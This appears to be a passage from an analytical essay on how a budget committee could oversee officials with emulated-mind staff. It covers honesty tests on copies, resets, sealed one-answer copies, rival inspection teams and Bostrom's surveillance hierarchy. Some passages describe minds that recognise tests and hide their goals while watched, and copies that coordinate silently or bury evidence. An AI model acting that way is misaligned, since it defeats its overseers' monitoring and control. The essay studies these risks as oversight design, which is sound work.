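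Staff can also mislead their employers without meaning to. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018) reports a 2016 survey that asked senior congressional staff what their members' constituents wanted on policies such as raising the federal minimum wage and repealing the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law. Staff systematically misjudged constituents' opinions. The survey answers and two experiments within the survey linked these errors to reliance on conservative and business interest groups.

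How much flood risk voters would accept for better hospitals is the sort of question these staff got wrong, even though they worked for politicians who needed the voters' support. Their errors have no bearing on the flood forecast itself. Emulated staff might do worse, because they would live at several times human speed, mostly among other emulations, and might hear from the budget office far more often than from anyone living by the river. But they could read every opinion poll in the country in a morning. If the errors come from whom staff listen to, speed alone will not fix them, but a committee could require staff to consult polls. A simpler precaution is for members to decide such questions themselves.

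House members with more experienced legislative staff advanced more bills, and more significant ones, according to *How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking* (Crosson, Lorenz and colleagues, 2018), which used staff records from 1994 to 2013. Most of the benefit went to committee chairs, who have the powers to make use of good staff, and to the newest members, who have the most to learn. The Center for Effective Lawmaking, describing the same research, stresses that the quality of a member's staff matters, not the quantity.

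Effective politicians probably attract experienced staff, which could explain part of this. A sudden loss of staff is a better test, and one came in 1995, when the House barred certain staffed groups of legislators from directly using its official resources. LegBranch's *Losing staff can make you a less effective lawmaker* reports that the leaders of these groups became less effective on several measures, after allowing for party standing and positions of influence. Together, the two findings are fairly good evidence that staff help legislators do their jobs.

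The job in these studies is passing bills, though, and a bill's progress is easy to see. None of them measured whether staff helped members catch a dishonest official. With that reservation, the studies suggest that the value of emulated staff would depend on the overseers' formal powers. A committee that can reverse transfers would get more from good staff than one that can only write reports. The studies also suggest that experience matters. An emulated analyst running at five times human speed could gain twenty-five years of experience in five calendar years, and would never need to retire. She would help her members more effectively, and on Aghion and Tirole's account she would also gain more real authority, since the most experienced person is the hardest to overrule.

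### How many violations the committee would catch

So far there are reasons to expect that staff will usually help, will sometimes hide things, and will make members check less for themselves. An illustration with invented figures can put these together. Suppose that the committee alone catches 5 per cent of the officials' violations. Staff catch 80 per cent when they are faithful, meaning that they look properly and report what they find. They are faithful in 90 per cent of cases, and in the rest they report that all is well. With staff, the committee catches:

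0.9 × 0.8 = 72 per cent

Staff do not have to be very faithful to be worth having. If they are faithful in a proportion p of cases, the committee catches 0.8p of violations, compared with 0.05 without them, so they help whenever p is above 6.25 per cent. On these assumptions, staff who betrayed the committee nine times out of ten would still raise the share of violations caught from 5 to 8 per cent.

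It also makes surprisingly little difference to the total whether members keep checking. If they do, and their 5 per cent applies equally to violations that staff overlooked or hid, the share caught rises from 72 to 73.4 per cent. Members could understandably decide that this isn't worth their time. Staff hide ten of every 100 violations, and members' checks expose on average only one hidden violation for every 200 violations. But those checks might reveal the staff's dishonesty, and members who stop checking have no way of finding out that p has fallen.

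A false clearance may also do more harm than an ordinary miss. An ordinary miss leaves the question open for journalists, auditors or a rival official. If staff have examined a transfer and cleared it, other people may not bother to look, and the director can wave the clearance at anyone who does. Suppose the members have stopped checking. Without staff, they miss 95 violations in 100. With staff, they miss 28, each of which now carries a false clearance. The staff leave them worse off only if a false clearance costs more than

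0.95 / 0.28 ≈ 3.4

times as much as an ordinary miss. The less faithful the staff, the lower this threshold:

| Staff are faithful in | Committee catches | Staff do harm if a false clearance costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of cases | 80% | 4.75 ordinary misses |
| 90% | 72% | 3.4 |
| 50% | 40% | 1.6 |
| 20% | 16% | 1.1 |
| 6.25% | 5% | 1.0 |

For a single transfer, a multiple of 3.4 seems unlikely, because the money is gone either way. It is easier to imagine for an offence that continues until someone stops it, such as an official secretly running extra copies of herself. If a clearance means that outsiders discover the copies after four years instead of one, the harm roughly quadruples.

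These results favour staff, but they omit a good deal and assume that staff examine every decision. If staff examine only a random tenth, as in the earlier office with a hundred officials, they catch 7.2 per cent of violations and would have to be faithful in 62.5 per cent of cases to beat the members.

The example also assumes that staff make no false charges. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 transfers are violations, and staff wrongly accuse officials over 1 per cent of the 980 sound ones. They would bring the committee about 14 true charges and 10 false ones, and no lay person could tell which were which. Those 10 would be honest mistakes, but dishonest staff could also accuse an official because they wanted her job for someone else, or threaten to accuse her unless she paid them. Because the committee would punish the officials they accused, staff would have power over officials without being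 accountable to anyone.

Staff would also be more likely to hide serious violations than trivial ones, because a trivial transfer is rarely worth a bribe. If the 10 per cent of violations that staff hide account for half of all the harm, staff still catch 72 per cent of violations, but those account for only 40 per cent of the harm. And if all the staff are copies of one person, being faithful 90 per cent of the time might mean that one group of copies in ten is dishonest in every case it handles.

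Staff also control what the members see, which matters more than any single false report. Members will skim most of the fifty recommendations, and the staff decide their order, length and wording. An analyst who wanted to protect the director could report the flood transfer truthfully as item 38, in a paragraph about rainfall statistics, instead of clearing it. Nobody could later accuse her of hiding anything, and she would count as faithful by the example's definition.

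The example leaves out deterrence, which would favour the staff. It holds the number of violations fixed, but officials who think they have a 72 per cent chance of getting caught would presumably commit fewer than those who think the chance is 5 per cent. This effect might be larger than all the others, but it depends on the officials believing that the staff are honest, and a director who has bribed them knows they aren't.

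### Who watches the staff

If the members worry about their staff, the obvious response is to hire someone to check them. *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust* (Shapiro, 1987) examines what societies do when people have to rely on strangers. Shapiro, a sociologist, defines trust as a relationship in which one party invests resources, authority or responsibility in another to act on its behalf, for an uncertain return. People enter such relationships because they lack expertise or access. A corporate board depends on what managers tell it, and investors depend on certified auditors, partly because opening a company's books to everybody would reveal its trade secrets.

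The same lack of expertise and access lets agents abuse trust, so societies add safeguards such as rules of procedure, entry requirements, specialist police and insurance. But the people who run the safeguards have to be trusted too, as Shapiro points out, and the safeguards can create new opportunities for abuse. People whose trust has failed often respond by trusting somebody else as well, which she compares to throwing good money after bad.

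A committee whose hydrologist had taken a bribe might react in just that way, by appointing inspectors over its staff. In the same illustration, suppose the inspectors notice 72 per cent of the staff's betrayals, and faithful staff then redo those cases. The committee would catch about 78 per cent of violations, up from 72. Inspectors of the inspectors could add at most another two points or so, since even perfectly faithful staff catch only 80 per cent. Shapiro's warning therefore seems right about the third layer but too pessimistic about the first, which raised the committee's rate from 5 per cent to 72. These figures assume that inspectors and staff fail independently of each other. Inspectors who came from the staff's own lineage, or who expected to work for the budget office next year, would add much less. The committee could also hire a second staff to check the first and reward each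 for exposing the other, but this has difficulties of its own.

Leonid Hurwicz, who shared the 2007 Nobel economics prize for his work on designing institutions, addressed the same regress in his prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (Hurwicz 2007). The lecture starts from the Roman poet Juvenal, who doubted that husbands could trust the men they hired to guard their wives. If guardians need guardians, and those need guardians in turn, enforcement would take infinitely many, which Hurwicz notes is "not usually available".

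Hurwicz distinguishes legal strategies, which the rules allow, from illegal ones, which people can choose anyway. Enforcement succeeds if the illegal strategies are less attractive than the legal ones. Tirole's condition for bribes applies the same idea, since a large enough reward makes reporting the proof at least as attractive as selling silence. But Hurwicz adds that someone who normally obeys the law may see no advantage in it if everybody else is cheating. An honest analyst whose colleagues all take the director's money would be in that position, and the committee's reward might not be enough to protect her.

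Then he turns to everyday observation, which he thinks is less bleak than Juvenal, and describes several things that stop the regress. The first is physical devices, such as spikes in a parking lot that slash the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit, so that no guard has to stand there. Such devices could do more with emulated staff than with human staff. The committee could have hardware that records every message between its staff and the budget office, or that cannot connect the two at all. Hurwicz calls physical devices perhaps the least important of his factors, and here someone has to install the recorder, read the records and repair the machine, so the committee has to place some of its trust in a technician. That may still be worthwhile, because a biological engineer can check whether a cable connects two machines but could not check a flood forecast.

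In Hurwicz's view, elections also help, even in a society with no especially honest people. Voters can dismiss the committee's members, which gives the members a reason to care whether their staff are any good. The voters do not have to understand river models or know who the staff are, since they will notice if their houses flood. But a bad forecast can go unnoticed for years, and by the time of the flood the members who relied on it may have retired. Elections can end the regress for failures that hurt people soon and often, but a committee could have judged those failures by their results without hiring staff.

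Hurwicz puts more weight on people he calls "intervenors", whose own ethics rule out corruption and who have enough power, money, charisma or public respect to discourage misconduct by the guardians below them. Well-functioning societies try to pick judges and rulers from among them. He thinks such people may be rare, but a chain of guardians needs only one near the top, as long as she pays attention. She still has to find out what the guardians below her are doing, so in the budget case she would need to be an expert as well as honest, which makes such people rarer still. Emulation could change this more than it changes the other remedies, because a country that found one such person and scanned her without damaging her honesty could employ as many copies of her as it liked. It would first have to be sure it had found the right person, because every copy would share any flaw it had missed.

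## Selecting, testing and resetting emulated staff

An employer can give emulated staff surprise honesty tests any number of times, because each test can use a new copy started from the same saved state, with no memory of earlier tests. An employer can surprise a human analyst only a few times, because she remembers each test and expects the next. Shulman suggested using repeated tests on copies to find staff with trustworthy motives. Testers would give the copies psychological tests and put them in staged situations while monitoring the emulation software. The results would show how loyal any further copy of that state would be on its first day at work.

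### Three hundred bribes

Suppose testers give 300 copies of the committee's hydrologist 300 different offers from someone playing the budget director, and every copy refuses. The offers have to differ because identical copies in an identical scene would do much the same thing. If a copy accepts such offers with probability q, the chance of seeing no acceptance in n tests is (1 − q)ⁿ. This falls below 5 per cent once q is above roughly 3/n, which is 1 per cent here, so the committee can be fairly confident that she would accept fewer than one offer in a hundred. At the memo's price of $8,000 per experienced hour, 300 one-hour tests would cost $2.4 million. Even a rate of one in a hundred would be risky, because she would then have a 63 per cent chance of accepting at least one of a hundred genuine offers.

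Lay members can follow this kind of evidence even if they can't judge a river forecast. They can watch a recording of the hydrologist turning down a bribe, and they can write some of the offers themselves. They can also test her skill on records from similar rivers, which avoids waiting a century for results from their own. Suppose she and the director's model both forecast flood risk for the same hundred past winters without seeing what happened, and her average is 10 per cent while the model's is 2 per cent. If ten of those winters brought floods, the members have good reason to believe her over the model.

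Overseers would still have to trust the testers, who could write offers that are easy to refuse, leave failures out of their report, or test one saved state and deliver another. An engineer could catch the substitution by comparing the files. Rival parties could each appoint testers, which would make failures more difficult to hide. Weak tests are harder to rule out, because a convincing imitation of the director must discuss the river model as she would, and the people writing the scene probably know less hydrology than she does. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) considers institutions made of emulations, raises a similar difficulty. Testers need a test that works on minds abler than those they know, but they can check it only on minds of roughly familiar ability. He adds that minds of human ability can hide their goals while someone is watching, so testing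 should never stop.

Hanson describes a way to keep it going. He expects emulations to agree to spend some of their time in simulations that they cannot tell from reality. An emulation in an unusual situation will then suspect a simulation, which makes her especially loyal just when loyalty matters. Suppose a bribe is worth V to the hydrologist, accepting a staged one would cost her L, and she thinks an offer is staged with probability s. Accepting pays only if

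(1 − s) × V > s × L

so she refuses whenever s is above V / (V + L). For a bribe worth $30,000 and a penalty of $100,000 the threshold is 23 per cent, and four staged offers for every ten real ones would deter her. If the director's whole lineage pooled its money to make an offer worth $600,000, the committee would need more than six staged offers for each real one. Seven of them, at an hour each, cost $56,000, while on Tirole's approach the committee would pay $600,000 for every piece of proof. This works only while real and staged offers look alike. A director could show that hers was real by mentioning, for example, an unpublished correction to the river model that no tester could have devised.

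Tests also favour people who recognise them. Suppose ten of 100 candidates are dishonest, all the honest ones pass, and two of the dishonest ones recognise the test and behave well. Then 92 pass, and a committee that picks one of them at random has about a 2 per cent chance of picking a dishonest one, compared with 10 per cent before testing. But if it fills every post with copies of that person, there is a 2 per cent chance that its entire staff is dishonest. If it instead hires copies of three different candidates and follows the majority, the chance that dishonest staff control the result falls to about one in 700. That figure assumes that the three choices fail independently, which is doubtful if the same trick works on the test every time.

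### Resetting staff before they change

Test results apply to a saved state, and copies change once they start work. An analyst who deals with the budget office for years may make friends there or come to share its view of flood risk. Shulman proposes replacing each copy, after a short period of work, with a fresh one from the same saved state. He reserves this method for members of a superorganism because staff would have to accept being replaced. Each reset would restore whatever loyalty the testers found, along with any flaw they missed.

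Resetting also destroys what the staff have learned. In the flood case, the hydrologist needs 20 hours to examine the record. If the committee resets her after every eight hours and each fresh copy spends three hours reading her predecessor's notes, the work takes four copies and 29 hours. At five times human speed, this adds a tolerable delay of less than two hours, although each examiner costs another $72,000. The notes are a more serious weakness, because a copy that the director has won over can use them to mislead the next one.

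Shulman's partial remedy is to take a new snapshot once an emulation has absorbed the information a job requires. The committee could save the hydrologist after she has read the record and before anyone from the budget office speaks to her, then start every later copy from that point. It could also test copies from that snapshot with staged offers about the same case. But the director's office wrote most of the record, so the snapshot would include any influence the documents had on her.

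*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by the research organisation Forethought, examines whether institutions run by advanced AI could keep the same values for millions of years, and considers brain emulation as one tool for doing so. It recommends frequent resetting only for tasks that need little context. For other tasks, systems with less context than the worker would supervise it and test it repeatedly. These supervisors might not be able to judge every action, but they could stop a catastrophic one. For a novel or high-stakes decision, the institution would start several fresh copies, brief each differently, and have them discuss the answer. For example, three copies of a hydrologist could read the flood record in different orders, one starting with the raw river data, another with the director's reasons and the third with the objections of the firms that build flood walls. If all three arrive at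 about 10 per cent, the members know that the reading order did not produce the number. A majority vote among copies removes random errors, as Forethought notes, but it cannot remove an error they all share.

An analyst who is reset every month, and so forgets the committee's past business, may gain less real authority over the committee. But she would also be less useful. Hanson describes the same trade-off for temporary copies, which cut costs by a factor of two or three but lose the chance to learn from their tasks. Resetting her at the end of each case, after the members have voted, looks like a sensible compromise, because the analyst who did the work can answer their questions until then.

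The committee should also keep the old copy in storage. *Rules*, the chapter on law in *The Age of Em*, points out that people could use an archived copy of a mind from just before an event to infer what the person knew and intended. Archived copies of the budget office's staff would let the committee question the analyst who prepared the flood forecast, even if she had finished her work and been shut down the same afternoon. At 3.5 petabytes for each emulation, saving ten staff every working day would take nearly 9,000 petabytes a year, unless the committee stored only the changes.

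Predictability helps attackers too. If the hydrologist starts each case in the same state, an argument that won her over last month will probably work again. A director who obtained a copy of the saved state could test a thousand approaches in private and use the one that worked best, so a committee would have reason to guard the file. Hanson expects most emulations to fear "mind theft" for other reasons, since a thief could torture them, enslave them or extract their secrets.

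### A copy that can only answer yes or no

Some of the records that staff need are confidential, such as medical files or sealed bids. Hanson proposes a "spur", a copy made at the start of a working day that ends or retires by its close. According to *Rules*, an isolated police spur could examine any private data in detail and, if it found no violation, end after revealing only that. For this, the committee needs a sealed computer with a single permitted output and a definition of a violation clear enough for a yes-or-no answer. A biological engineer can check that the computer sends out only one answer far more easily than anyone can check the reasoning behind it.

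How far the committee can trust a single answer depends on how rare violations are. At the rates used earlier for ordinary staff (20 violations in 1,000 transfers, and false charges against 1 per cent of the sound ones), spurs that recognise 80 per cent of violations would be right 62 per cent of the time when they reported a violation. They would be wrong about only four in a thousand of the transfers they cleared. A second copy of the same person would add little, because she would tend to make the same mistakes. If the committee used spurs from two lineages whose errors were independent, and acted only when both reported a violation, those joint reports would be right about 99 per cent of the time, but the pair would catch only 13 of the 20 violations.

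Nobody can question an answer like this. An official accused by a spur does not know what she has supposedly done, so she cannot explain or justify her conduct, as Bovens's definition of accountability requires. The members could not ask the spur whether it had considered an innocent reading. A yes should therefore only open the records to ordinary staff, whom both sides can question. This gives up the accused official's confidentiality but protects everyone else's. A wrong no is harder to repair, because the official has been falsely cleared and the spur no longer exists to explain why.

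Hanson also imagines a "safe" that returns only one bit of information. Two emulations each put a copy inside. One copy explains something secret to the other, who reports whether she is convinced, and neither comes out. This lets one emulation show another that the other would agree if she knew the facts. He thinks rulers could use safes to reassure wary citizens, and the director might use one to justify a transfer that depends on secret intelligence. But the method relies on each emulation trusting her own copy's judgement. A biological legislator has no copy, so she would have to send the hydrologist, and would learn only whether the hydrologist agreed after an hour alone with a persuasive director.

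### Relatives on both sides

It would be a serious mistake to use staff from the director's lineage to check that lineage. Hanson expects emulations to trust their clans more than people today trust their families or even identical twins. In a passage from *The Age of Em* quoted on the economics website Econlib, emulations from large clans have perhaps billions of "super-twins" they can ask for help, and feel like expatriates among members of other clans. An analyst from the director's lineage would thus be examining someone much closer to her than a sister, on behalf of people she regarded as foreigners. Hanson predicts that clan nepotism will be a worse problem than family nepotism is now, and that it will make professional experts less reliable. *Rules* adds that clans may form stronger coalitions than families do, so legal decisions may need more protection from their influence.

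*Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson's reply to Shulman, argues that copies would not merge into vast groups with a single will. Shared values do not guarantee coordination, detecting and correcting differences in values may be expensive, and property rights, contracts and trade already bring most of the benefits. It also warns that, because evolution has long adapted people to loyal teams, making them more loyal might weaken other traits, such as mental agility. A committee therefore has reason not to choose the most devoted staff it can find, since it needs people who notice awkward facts.

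But the reply concedes that organisms and organisations often share values on a small scale, as in a team or a firm, and much less on the scale of a nation. It also predicts that copies of one intensely trained emulation would coordinate a little better than other workers. Twenty officials and ten staff are about the size of a team, so doubts about civilisations of copies do little to show that a budget office and its checkers could safely be copies of one person.

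Cutting communication between related copies would not be enough to stop them coordinating. Bostrom suggests that very capable artificial minds might coordinate with little or no contact by modelling how the others would respond. Copies would not need to be that capable, because each can guess what the other will do by asking what she would do herself. An analyst who finds a damaging message written by her own copy could bury it without being asked.

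A ban on shared lineage would be fairly easy to enforce. Hanson expects that emulations can usually verify whom they are dealing with and will want reliable records of their copy histories. The ban would also barely narrow the choice of staff, since it excludes only one of the thousand or so leading clans he describes. But it wouldn't prevent bribes paid to other members of the staff's lineage. The director could hire fifty copies of the committee's hydrologist for a new flood agency, at generous pay. The hydrologist would receive no money herself, and resetting her would not undo the favour, because the fifty copies would still have their jobs. The committee would have to look at what officials do for its staff's lineages anywhere in the government.

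### Joint teams from rival lineages

Shulman proposes a way for parties that distrust each other to carry out inspections. He imagines two states, each run by copies from a different lineage, that agree to restrict a dangerous technology. Each inspection team would contain copies from both lineages. The team would run inside an open-source program that protects it from tampering, and all its members would see the same sensory feeds. Each member could alert the outside world independently, but only in short public messages that leave no room for codes. The parties would regularly reset the team to its saved state so that neither could use what the inspectors learned for an attack.

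A parliament could adapt this by letting the government, the opposition and the courts each nominate a lineage for a team of three inspectors with full access to the budget office. If each inspector has a 10 per cent chance of having been corrupted, and the chances are independent, there is a one in 1,000 chance that all three have been. A larger team would also raise more false alarms. If each inspector wrongly raises the alarm in 1 per cent of cases, a team of three does so in about 3 per cent, or one or two of the committee's fifty cases each week. To give officials some protection against dishonest staff, the director's own lineage could also have an observer, who could contradict a false charge but not block an alarm.

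The method proves less when the rivals share an interest. For example, all parties might prefer to keep quiet about a transfer that paid for their own election campaigns. Although the program's source code is open, members who cannot read code must trust somebody who can. Engineers from every party could inspect it, but they would also have to check that the computers run only that program, and whether they can do so depends on who owns the machines. A joint team differs from rival staffs who argue opposite sides before the members, because its inspectors examine the same record together and do not have to agree on anything.

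### Bostrom's institution

Bostrom combines several of these tools in a scheme for making emulations cleverer without corrupting them. A few emulations receive each enhancement first, and a panel of their unenhanced peers studies the effects before anyone else receives it. Those who turn out to be corrupt get no further enhancements and are kept out of important decisions. Some flaws may not appear until several enhancements later, so Bostrom suggests that unmodified peers keep reviewing the enhanced emulations, with the power to return them to an earlier state. A committee could introduce new training for its staff in the same way.

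Bostrom imagines a hierarchy with one police agent for every two workers, one special police agent for every two police agents, and so on up. Supervisors record everything their subordinates say and do but remain hidden from them. They can reward, punish, pause or delete a subordinate, or restore her to an earlier state, and they can test her with simulated invitations to a conspiracy. They might also listen to her inner monologue and alter her emotions. He thinks this structure could be stable even if each level were somewhat less clever than the one below it, which would allow a few humans to control it from the top.

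Because each layer is half the size of the one below, there are at most about as many supervisors as workers. If each layer is a fraction r of the one below, the supervisors add up to r / (1 − r) of the workforce, which is 100 per cent when r is a half and 11 per cent when it is a tenth. For the budget office's twenty emulations, rounding up gives layers of 10, 5, 3, 2 and 1, or 21 supervisors. The committee would then have to watch one mind working 200 hours a week instead of twenty working 4,000 hours between them.

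However, news of the flood transfer would have to pass through five layers to reach the members. If each layer passed on a true report 90 per cent of the time, and nobody caught the lapses, only 59 per cent of true reports would arrive. The layers are meant to catch lapses, so the real figure should be higher, but how much higher depends on the same tests and monitoring as the rest of the scheme. The hierarchy is also much better at detecting disloyalty than error. A supervisor who knows less hydrology than the analyst can see her accept a bribe, but probably cannot tell that she has misread the river data.

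Bostrom thinks such an "inverse meritocracy" of ordinary people probably would not survive a crisis in which the humans tried to undo the enhancements of most of its cleverest members. He leaves open whether one made of software would. He adds that extra parts create more ways to fail. Applying the scheme to the officials themselves would raise another problem, because an official whose supervisor can adjust her feelings is hardly responsible for her own conduct. The scheme therefore suits staff better than officials, though it may not be suitable for either.

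### Whether the copy is still the person

Members would probably choose staff by the reputation of the people scanned, which is evidence only if the emulation keeps the original's character. The main reason to doubt that it would is the 2026 memo's warning about errors in the learning rules. Scientists understand fairly well how neurons respond over milliseconds, but know much less about how connections change over hours and days, where small chemical differences matter. Antidepressants alter emotional processing, benzodiazepines impair memory formation, and a variant of a single enzyme measurably affects how people think. By contrast, people who lose a good deal of brain tissue can often still think and speak. By the memo's reasoning, an emulation with errors in its learning rules would probably seem coherent and recognisable while slowly becoming less like the original.

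An emulation could pass an hour-long test and still change later. Testing 300 copies for a working month of 160 hours would cost $384 million at the memo's prices, and even a month might be too short. Resetting works better here, because a copy that runs for two days accumulates only two days of error. The committee therefore has to balance the stability of short runs against the context that long cases need.

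Strictly, the committee needs trustworthy staff, whether or not they resemble the originals. Tests measure the emulation that will do the work, so a hydrologist whose character shifted in the scan could still be a good choice if she refused 300 bribes in testing. But the shift would make the biological hydrologist's record weaker evidence about the emulation, and her thirty years of honest work cover situations that no tester thought of.

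The memo also expresses doubt that even a perfect emulation would stay trustworthy in such unusual circumstances. Observers might see the change coming in the emulation software, but Shulman does not say how they would recognise disloyalty in it. Hanson suggests that emulations could read the surface of one another's minds by putting matching brain areas into matching states. If that works best between similar brains, a suspected analyst's copies would be the best at reading her mind, but also the most likely to protect her.

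Testers can also copy, test and reset AI assistants, and Forethought describes these methods mainly for AI, so the methods give the committee no reason to prefer emulations. One possible reason, from Bostrom's comparison, is that human-like minds have fear, pride, remorse and attachments, which help others predict them. Committee members have spent their lives reading people, though rapport matters little for checking a river model. Bostrom also notes that artificial minds might have simpler designs and explicitly stated motives, and he does not decide which kind would be easier to govern.

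### What staff would have to go through

If consciousness depends on how a brain processes information and not on what it is made of, a faithful emulation would be conscious, and these methods would be used on people. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group summary of an earlier chapter of Bostrom's book, describes copying an emulation and later turning the copy off as "in a sense killing a person". Hanson thinks emulations would see the copy as a part of themselves that they had chosen not to remember. Shulman cites a survey about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly more than a third of the philosophers surveyed accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer thought that she dies. But as he says, the survey asked only about a person's successors and not about copies who exist side by side, as most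 temporary staff would.

The length of a copy's separate life probably matters. A spur that ends after an hour loses an hour of memories, and its saved state carries on with the rest. A copy who has worked for five years has friendships and opinions that nobody else shares, and deleting her is much closer to an ordinary death. Frequent endings are therefore easier to justify one by one, but there are far more of them. With invented but plausible workloads, a year might look like this:

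| Method | Copies ended | What else they undergo |
|---|---|---|
| Testing one candidate with 300 offers | 300 | Deception and temptation |
| Resetting ten staff after every eight experienced hours | 12,500 | Lost memories |
| One spur for each transfer | 25,000 | Isolation |
| Joint team of three, reset weekly | 150 | Lost memories, constant observation |
| Bostrom's 21 supervisors over 20 emulations | Few, if all goes well | Total surveillance, punishment, altered emotions |

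Consent would remove much of the objection. *Shulman On Superorgs* notes that emulations can agree to the terms of a copy's life before the copy exists. Bostrom compares the hierarchy he first describes to a North Korean labour camp. He would instead use volunteers who could withdraw at any time, give them comfortable surroundings and time to rest, and store emulations that are ended so they could be restarted later in better conditions. He expects that a well-funded project could afford this if competition isn't too intense. Even so, people content to be deleted are an unusual group, and a committee that selects them may get less independence of mind than it wanted.

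The limits differ by method. Staged bribes seem acceptable if the staff have agreed to them in general terms. But the memo's doubt was about extreme circumstances, and to learn whether the hydrologist gives way to blackmail, testers would have to frighten hundreds of copies of her with convincing threats. A decent committee would not do that, so it would know least about her behaviour under the worst pressure. Resetting at the end of a case, with the old copy stored, is much easier to defend, and joint teams raise few further moral objections. Bostrom's safeguards would make his hierarchy more humane, but a committee that gave up punishing staff and altering their emotions would lose some of the control meant to keep the hierarchy stable.

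Single-report copies are the hardest to reconcile with a right to withdraw. A spur that has read 10,000 medical files and then decides it wants to live cannot simply leave with what it knows. The committee could pause it and restart it once the information was no longer confidential, but giving each of the year's 25,000 spurs one further year of experience would cost about $1.75 trillion at the memo's prices. Emulation would have to become thousands of times cheaper before a budget committee could honestly promise this.

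## Setting rival staffs against one another

The committee could hire two staffs and reward each for exposing the other's mistakes, instead of looking for one it can trust completely. In the flood case, the committee's hydrologist puts the risk at 10 per cent. Suppose a rival hydrologist from another lineage examines the same record and agrees with the director's estimate of 2 per cent. The members could not judge either forecast on its own, so it is not obvious why hearing both should help.

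### Two hydrologists who disagree

The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether a novice can reasonably trust one of two disagreeing experts over the other when she lacks the time or ability to learn the subject before she must decide. John Hardwig had argued that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman replies that she can lack the experts' reasons and still have her own reasons for thinking that one expert's reasons are better than the other's. He looks for such reasons in the experts' arguments, the number of other experts who agree with each, the opinion of people who assess experts, the experts' interests and their past records.

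Arguments help less than one might expect, because most of an expert's premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot check whether they are true. If the committee's hydrologist says that the director's model uses the wrong distribution for extreme rainfall, no member can tell whether she is right. Goldman calls statements that a novice can check exoteric. For example, if the hydrologist says that the gauge at the town bridge was broken for three of the winters in the data, a member can call the town to check. Novices also cannot judge how strongly an expert's premises support her conclusion.

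The members can still notice when one hydrologist answers every objection and her rival repeatedly has no reply. Goldman counts this as an inconclusive sign that the first hydrologist knows more. He is much warier of quick, smooth answers, which skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give without knowing more. Such answers are almost no evidence of expertise in emulations, because a hydrologist running at five times human speed has five seconds to think during what the members experience as a one-second pause.

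The director could also point out that all nineteen of her analysts agree with her. Goldman discusses a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes and are, intellectually, "merely his clones". Suppose experts X and Y both believe a hypothesis H. Their agreement should move a novice by this ratio:

[P(X believes H | H) / P(X believes H | not H)] × [P(Y believes H | X does, H) / P(Y believes H | X does, not H)]

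If Y is equally likely to follow X whether H is true or false, the second fraction equals 1 and Y adds nothing. Suppose the director accepts 80 per cent of sound forecasts and 20 per cent of unsound ones. Her acceptance then multiplies the odds that a forecast is sound by 4, and acceptance by an independent expert of equal skill would raise that factor to 16. A copy who agrees with her 95 per cent of the time, whether or not the forecast is sound, leaves the factor at 4, and so do nineteen such copies.

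In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea, but argues that the principle behind Goldman's proof is not true in general and that the proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. Even so, analysts who are copies of the director and work from her files are about as dependent on her as anyone could be. Goldman allows that someone who hears X's reasons, looks for objections X never considered and still agrees adds evidence. The members would therefore learn more from one analyst copied from someone else than from the director's whole office.

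Credentials have a similar weakness because, on Goldman's account, they ultimately rest on agreement with the experts who award them. A novice can more easily find out about experts' interests. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38 per cent of reports funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. But a bias that affects a whole field is hard for outsiders to spot, as when researchers exaggerate the strength of their evidence to attract funding.

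Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of all. A layperson in 2000 could not tell whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe in April 2130, but anyone there on the day can see whether the forecaster was right. If an expert repeatedly gets such questions right before laypeople can answer them, a novice can infer that she has special knowledge without understanding it. Goldman's juror cannot look up the witnesses' records, but a committee hires its own experts and can insist on track records in advance. Forecasting past winters without seeing what happened, as in the earlier tests, provides such a record, and it holds for every new copy started from the same saved state.

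Goldman calls his conclusion "a cause for neither elation nor gloom". *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* also argues that novices have little hope of settling the disputed question for themselves and, as its title suggests, is pessimistic about the alternatives too. The members are better placed than most novices because they can decide who the two experts are, what each must hand over and what each gets paid.

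### When competition brings out the evidence

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examine the belief that a decision-maker learns everything relevant if people with different interests compete to persuade her. They find that when the parties can hide evidence but cannot fake it, a shrewd decision-maker who knows the subject and the parties' motives may not need competition. For example, the members might know that the director has a flood forecast and that she wants the transfer. If she refuses to show the forecast, they can assume the worst possible figure. A director with a better forecast than that would gain by showing it, so only a director with the worst forecast has no reason to.

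Members who don't know what studies the office might have can't reason like this. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition is not generally enough to protect unsophisticated decision-makers like these, though it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed or if the decision-maker is trying to promote the parties' own welfare. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's restatement, full disclosure requires that at least one party want the truth known, whatever it is.

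Suppose the true flood risk is 6 per cent, the director wants the members to think it is low, and a hydrologist employed by the river towns wants them to think it is high. If the members believe the risk is 2 per cent, the hydrologist will show them evidence that it is higher, and if they believe it is 10 per cent, the director will show them evidence that it is lower. Neither has to be impartial, and the members do not need to know beforehand that the evidence exists.

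This works only if both sides know the facts and would lose too much by lying (Vaccari 2023). The director's damaging message meets that condition, but a river forecast does not. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen 2019) shows that when advisers lose something by disclosing evidence, each may disclose less because others are disclosing, and adding advisers can leave the person they advise worse off.

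Evidence also has to be found before anyone can disclose it. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why a decision-maker might hire partisans to look for evidence, and *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates the model. The committee can shift money to hospitals, shift it to flood defences or leave the budget alone. Evidence may exist for either shift, and if it turns up for both or neither, the committee leaves the budget alone. Investigating one side takes effort K and finds evidence with probability x. Everyone can see the evidence, and nobody can forge or conceal it. But the committee cannot write a contract that depends on effort or evidence, so it can tie pay only to its decision.

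An advocate for one side wins if she finds evidence and her opponent doesn't. If she gets w for winning and nothing otherwise, she will do the work as long as

w ≥ K / (x(1 − x))

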